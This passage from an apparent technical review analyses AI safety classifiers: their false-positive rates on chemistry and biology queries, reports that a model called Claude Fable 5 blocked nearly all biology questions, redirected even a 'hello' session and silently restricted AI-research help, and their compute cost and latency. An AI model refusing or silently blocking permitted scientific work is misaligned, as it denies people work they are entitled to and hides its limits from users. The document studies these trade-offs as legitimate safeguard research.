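Cunningham and colleagues held their first two systems to a single, much stricter limit of 0.1% on WildChat. Refusal rates in production were 0.073% and 0.038%, so WildChat overestimated them by a different amount for each system. A public dataset is good enough for comparing classifiers at the same setting, but a developer still has to measure refusals among its own users.

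A low overall limit also does little to protect people who ask about rare subjects. If chemistry made up 1% of the conversations in a calibration set, a classifier could block a tenth of those conversations and still meet a 0.1% limit, provided it blocked nothing else.

### Chemistry questions and the cost to specialists

Sharma and colleagues measured how often the chemical-weapons system refused harmless requests about chemistry. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find chemistry conversations in WildChat, then sampled 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn ones. Without classifiers, the model refused 3.6% of them. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 3.4 percentage points, about nine times the increase on general traffic.

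The difference becomes more noticeable with repeated use. If each conversation has a 0.38% chance of an added refusal, a person who starts 30 has about an 11% chance of meeting at least one. At 3.4%, the chance is about 65%. Both calculations assume that refusals are independent, but someone who works on one sensitive topic would probably meet them repeatedly.

Some of the refusals counted in the 3.4% may have been correct. The paper calls these conversations benign, but the published prompt for selecting them asked only whether they sought information about chemistry, and it listed acquiring chemicals as a qualifying topic.

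This doubt applies much less to exam questions. The system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in the much harder GPQA, so the classifiers could mostly affect people who ask advanced questions. Sharma and colleagues think the classifier lacks the knowledge to distinguish difficult but harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which supports that explanation. However, the team fixed robustness at 20% for the comparison, far below that of the finished system, so the improvement may be smaller at a realistic setting.

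The change to probes may have made the problem worse, because the probe flags harmless science more often. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much more often, and they don't break down their published figure of 0.050% by subject, so the effect on scientists can't be determined from it.

### Prompted classifiers and self-review

The three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet all added more refusals than the trained chemical-weapons classifiers. Sharma and colleagues give no exact figures for the prompted versions, but the chart's scale ends at 3%, so they seem to have refused no more than about 3% of conversations. Even the worst of them was far more usable than the prototype that refused 44%, although the prompted versions guarded against a narrower danger.

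Some of the false alarms probably came from the prompts, which told the classifier to flag any attempt to use a cipher or a new language, whatever its content. This rule covers a novelist who teaches Claude an invented language as well as an attacker who teaches it a code. The trained input classifier has the same weakness. Such a broad rule makes attacks harder to hide, but it also flags harmless requests such as puzzles.

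The evidence on self-review is much harder to compare with these rates, because none of the self-review studies described earlier measured refusals on live traffic. The most recent result, the fall in needless refusals for Qwen3-VL-32B, came from a test of harmless questions with images. The best result on text came in 2023, when GPT-3.5 flagged none of its own 50 harmless answers.

A perfect score on 50 answers can't show that a refusal rate is low enough for a large product. If a reviewer flags none of $n$ harmless items, the upper 95% limit on its false-positive rate is roughly $3/n$, or 6% for 50 items. A developer would need about 6,000 harmless items with no false positives to support a claim that the rate is below 0.05%. The published tests therefore don't show whether prompted self-review on a current model could match the trained classifiers.

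### Most blocks can be wrong even when few requests are blocked

A very low refusal rate doesn't mean that a blocked user is probably dangerous. Take a million conversations, ten of which are harmful, and a system that flags 0.05% of them. It blocks 500 conversations. Even if it catches all ten harmful ones, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{10}{0.0005\times 1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{10}{500}=2\%.$$

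Of the system's 500 blocks, 490 (98%) stop harmless conversations, even though it lets through more than 99.95% of harmless traffic. If it missed two of the 10 harmful conversations, only 1.6% of its blocks would be correct.

The number ten is invented, and the result changes a great deal with it:

| Harmful conversations per million | Correct blocks, at best | Wrong blocks, at best | False-positive rate, at best |
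|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 490 | 0.049% |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.040% |
| 400 | 400 | 100 | 0.010% |

The flag rate is 0.05% in every row. An operator who knows only that figure can't tell whether nearly all the blocks are mistakes or most are justified. To find out, people have to examine a sample of both blocked and allowed conversations.

Whether 490 mistaken blocks are too many depends on how much harm the ten correct ones prevent. A developer may reasonably accept that many to avoid helping someone build weapons that could kill thousands of people. A single flag would still be a poor basis for banning an account or reporting a user, because the person flagged would usually be innocent.

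### Claude Fable 5 and complaints from researchers

The low rates in the 2026 paper also depend on how narrow Anthropic's rules were. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters as a defence against long, end-to-end weapons work and says they aren't intended to block general scientific discussion. Its rules for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 were broader. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user help that was unavailable elsewhere.

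A blocked user usually still gets an answer from a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would be redirected (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

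*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI, an outside testing company, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Because these tests include many technical questions, their refusal rates can't be compared with an average over all traffic, but they are closer to what a specialist would experience.

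Some blocks had no apparent connection with a dangerous subject. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one where he typed only "hello!". The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes his report and several similar ones. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model receives, including files and memory, so something other than a user's latest message can trigger them. Famulare said that no files or tool results were present, which makes a fault more likely in his case. Individual reports can't establish how common such faults were. The Register estimates that Claude has 18 to 30 million users, so a wrongful block for only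 0.05% of them would affect 9,000 to 15,000 people.

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, at first without showing users when the restriction applied, and AI researchers objected. The company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he had expected extra false positives at launch but considered silent manipulation of users a horrible precedent. Hidden restrictions also make over-refusal harder to measure, because users may blame the model for a poor answer instead of reporting a mistaken block.

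In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with a rewritten constitution that described harmless uses in more detail. In the company's tests, fallbacks related to biology fell by about 85%. If nearly every biology query had triggered a fallback at launch, roughly one in seven still would. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't publish catch rates from before and after the change. The classifier may therefore have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, more permissive overall, or both.

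Even after the update, Fable 5 redirects many questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research. As of September 2026, the company's help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Both statements can be true if Anthropic counts a block as correct whenever the subject is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm. Redirecting a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question would then count as a correct detection. The researcher may also have to pay for the attempt, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output.

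More training can't remove all these refusals, because a vaccine developer and a weapons developer may need to ask the same question about growing a pathogen. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic instead considers who is asking and gives approved professionals access to some Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

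## Computing cost and delay

A chatbot's operator pays to run a check on every exchange, harmless or not, and with millions of users this can make a defence too expensive. A slow check can also make the chatbot unpleasant to use, even if it never blocks anything.

### The cost formula

Sharma and colleagues estimated the cost of their checks from Anthropic's API prices, which are set separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. In 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai, the model read an average of $N = 19{,}323$ tokens and wrote $M = 607$. The input is probably so long because each new message goes to the model with the earlier conversation and any attached files.

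The input checker reads the $N$ tokens and the output checker reads the $M$ tokens. They also write $K_I$ and $K_O$ tokens of their own. A checker that gives only a verdict writes one token, while the chain-of-thought checkers wrote averages of 233 and 250. If the guarded model costs $p_{\text{in}}$ per token read and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token written, and the checker costs $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$, the overhead is

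$$\frac{(N+M)\,q_{\text{in}}+(K_I+K_O)\,q_{\text{out}}}{N\,p_{\text{in}}+M\,p_{\text{out}}}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*. Claude 3.5 Haiku cost $0.80 and $4 after a price cut, according to Willison's *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%* (2024). At those prices, an average exchange cost 6.708 cents on Sonnet alone, and the two trained Haiku classifiers added 1.595 cents, or 23.8%. This matches the published overhead of 23.7% apart from rounding.

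Sharma and colleagues show the compute used by their prompted checkers only in a chart, so the table gives figures calculated from the formula. The chart's scale ends at 200% of the guarded model's compute, which is consistent with the calculated total of just under 200% for the checker that uses the most.

| Pair of checkers | Calculated overhead |
|---|---|
| Trained Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.8% |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku (hypothetical) | 23.8% |
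| Trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the bounty prototype | 89.2% |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, verdict only | 89.2% |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought | 99.9% |

Training alone saves almost no compute, because a trained model uses as much as a prompted model of the same size to read the same tokens. The drop from 89% to 24% comes from using a smaller model. Training may make the smaller model accurate enough, but the comparison didn't include a prompted Haiku, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by skipping the training.

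The overhead is also a ratio of prices, so it can change when the computation doesn't. Before the price cut in December 2024, Haiku cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and the same classifiers would have had an overhead of 29.7%.

The formula leaves out the cost of the checker's instructions, on the assumption that the system has cached (stored) the results of processing them. The calculated cost is therefore the same for the 32-shot and zero-shot checkers. But Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for reading cached text. If each of the 32 examples were 500 tokens long (an invented figure), they would add about 14 percentage points to the overhead.

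The trained classifiers' computing overhead is 23.8 points, of which 23.1 come from processing the input and 0.7 from the output classifier.

### Self-review at the same prices

Self-review uses the guarded model itself, so a developer can't save money by choosing a smaller reviewer, but can save by giving the model less to read or by reusing text it has already processed. Same-context review can read the conversation from the cache, which cost $0.30 per million tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fresh-context review of the answer alone is billed at the full price, but the input averages only 607 tokens.

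The next table gives the formula's results for the Claude.ai average and for an invented shorter exchange with 2,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer. A reviewer that reasons writes 250 tokens. As before, the calculation leaves out the instructions.

| Check | Claude.ai average | Shorter exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Same-context review, verdict only | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| Same-context review, with reasoning | 14.5% | 33.4% |
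| Fresh-context review of the answer, verdict only | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Fresh-context review of the answer, with reasoning | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Fresh-context review of the whole exchange, verdict only | 89.2% | 55.7% |
| Repeating the answer in a fresh context | 16.3% | 66.7% |
| Trained Haiku classifiers | 23.8% | 14.8% |

If the self-reviewer gives only a verdict, same-context review costs less than reviewing the answer alone when the input is under nine times as long as the answer. The average Claude.ai input was about 32 times as long as the answer, so reviewing the answer alone was cheaper there.

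However, a reviewer that sees only the answer can't interpret code names defined in the request. Giving the whole exchange to a reviewer with a fresh context costs ten times as much as reading it from the cache. Continuing the same conversation is therefore the cheapest way to give a self-reviewer the full context, but the attacker's story can then influence the review, and the model can be lenient towards text it has just produced.

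These figures assume the conversation is already in the cache. Anthropic charged 25% more than the normal input price to store text there, so a developer who cached conversations only for the review would pay another 21.6%. If the product already cached its whole input, the guarded model would cost 1.49 cents per exchange instead of 6.71. Same-context review with reasoning would still cost 0.97 cents, but that would now add 65% to the cost of the exchange. Trained Haiku classifiers that also cached the input would add about 14%.

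Asking for a revision takes more compute than asking for a verdict because the model has to write a second answer. A critique of 250 tokens followed by a full rewrite would add about 37% on the Claude.ai average.

At more recent prices, cost is a weak reason to prefer either trained classifiers or prompted self-review. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. With the 2025 token counts, a pair of classifiers at Haiku 5.5's prices would add 4.5% to the cost of Sonnet 5.5. Because Sonnet 5.5 reads cached text for $0.10 per million tokens, same-context review would also add 4.5% if the model gives only a verdict, or about 10% if it also writes out its reasoning.

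### The reductions reported in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues compare the compute used by their newer systems with that used by their own version of the older pair of classifiers. If the older pair uses 100 units, the single exchange classifier uses 150, the two-stage cascade 27.8 and the production system 3.5. The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction, compares the production system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold.

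In the cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.10\times 1\approx 0.43.$$

The two-stage design therefore saves a factor of about 2.3. The total drop from 150 to 27.8 was a factor of 5.4, so the rest came from a newer model and more efficient software. (The paper credits the updated second classifier alone with a threefold saving, which is somewhat more than these figures imply.)

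Because the first classifier read every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost. Replacing it with a linear probe removed nearly all of that and left the other 23%. The probe also passed on less traffic, about 5.5%. Together, these two changes explain the final figure:

$$27.8\times 0.23\times\frac{5.5}{10}\approx 3.5.$$

The probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

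In tests on stored attacks, a probe and a small classifier together used a hundredth of the computation of the classifier alone, with no loss of robustness. The saving was smaller in production, where 5.5% of traffic went on to the classifier and the system used about an eighteenth of the computation needed to run the classifier on everything.

A developer can also reuse most of the guarded model and retrain a copy of its final layer as a classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that this detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% overhead. They give the retrained layer's overhead as 4.25%, but call that figure illustrative because the real one depends on confidential details of the model. They had not tested this method or their probes against adaptive attacks.

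The same study estimated the computing cost of adding a classification question to the end of the guarded model's prompt at about 3%. The method is similar to same-context review with a bare verdict, which costs 8.9% in the price calculation above. The API price of cached text may therefore overstate the computation it requires, and a developer that runs its own model might pay less for self-review than an API customer.

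The 2026 paper doesn't give enough information to convert the relative figures into overhead on the guarded model. Anthropic gives one conversion, saying that the production system would add roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The original 23.7% can't validly be multiplied by 3.5%, even though the result (0.8%) is similar, because the older pair in the 2026 comparison used a smaller output classifier than the 2025 system did and guarded a different model.

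The overhead also depends on the guarded model's price. The production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose list price was a fifth of Opus 4's. At list prices, running a Haiku 4.5 classifier on 5.5% of average exchanges would add about 0.3% to the cost of Opus 4 and 1.6% to that of Sonnet 4.5. Suspicious exchanges may be longer than average, and list prices aren't the same as computing costs, but an overhead of a few percent at most seems likely for either model.

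### When the user has to wait

A check on the user's message can delay the first word of the answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a small classifier can avoid this delay by running in parallel with the guarded model. A checker that reasons before giving a verdict is slower. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the average 233 tokens of reasoning would take almost five seconds, during which the user would see nothing. A two-stage system adds a delay only when it sends an exchange to the second stage.

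Streaming checks run while the model is writing. A separate classifier is always at least one step behind, because it can't score a token until the guarded model has produced it. A probe can calculate its score as the model writes. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the answer in batches, so the operator must either hold back each batch until it is scored or risk briefly showing harmful text. Larger batches increase either the wait or the amount of harmful text that users might see.

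A self-reviewer usually needs the finished draft. At 50 tokens per second, the average answer of 607 tokens takes 12 seconds to write, and 250 tokens of reasoning take another five. The user would wait about 17 seconds for the first word, instead of almost no time without the review.

The model could instead review the answer in stages. If a reviewer with a fresh context reread the growing answer after every 100 tokens, it would read about 2,700 tokens in total. Without caching, its overhead on the Claude.ai average would rise from 2.7% to 12.3%. Anthropic's streaming output classifier avoids this rereading by storing earlier computations. Sharma and colleagues assume one pass over the finished answer, so their estimate leaves out any extra computation from streaming.

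Delay matters less when nobody is waiting to read the answer, as in an overnight job. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait, which halves the cost of a prompted review of past conversations. Such a review can identify attackers and reveal new jailbreak methods, but it can't stop an answer from reaching the user.

### The cost of building and maintaining a check

The price per exchange excludes the cost of building and updating a trained classifier, and neither of Anthropic's main papers gives a total. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts to train classifiers that covered only biological weapons and checked only the user's input. A full system also needs examples of harmful answers, which Anthropic generated with a helpful-only model. Few companies other than the large AI developers are likely to have a capable model of that kind.

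Whether the investment pays off depends on traffic. At the 2025 prices, replacing prompted Sonnet checkers with trained Haiku classifiers saved about 4.4 cents per exchange. If the classifiers cost $1 million to build (an invented figure), the developer would recover the money after about 23 million exchanges. A service with a million exchanges a day would reach that point in just over three weeks, while one with 10,000 a day would need more than six years.

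A self-reviewer that reads only the answer and gives a verdict without an explanation costs about 0.2 cents per exchange, while the two trained classifiers together cost 1.6 cents. The classifiers would therefore never recover their cost through savings over this reviewer, and only better protection or fewer mistaken refusals could justify the extra expense.

Red-teaming is expensive too. Anthropic paid $150,000 in rewards across its first bounty programme and the 2025 public demo. A developer who wanted the same level of evidence for a self-reviewer would have to pay for similar testing, so this cost doesn't favour either approach.

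Probes take comparatively little compute to train. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training data and found that more didn't help. They recomputed the guarded model's activations during training because moving stored activations took longer. They could also train several probes on the same activations at once. But a probe is fitted to one model's activations, so a developer who replaces the guarded model has to train a new probe. A separate classifier reads text, so it can often stay in use, although the developer should still test it with the new model.

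Probes also require access to the activations, which companies that use a closed model through an API don't normally have. Those companies can add self-review, a prompted classifier or a separate guard model to whatever safeguards the provider already runs. If they use an open guard such as Llama Guard, they don't have to pay to train it, but they still have to pay to run it. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters. If the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 read each exchange once, it would therefore add about 17% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model and about 150% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model.
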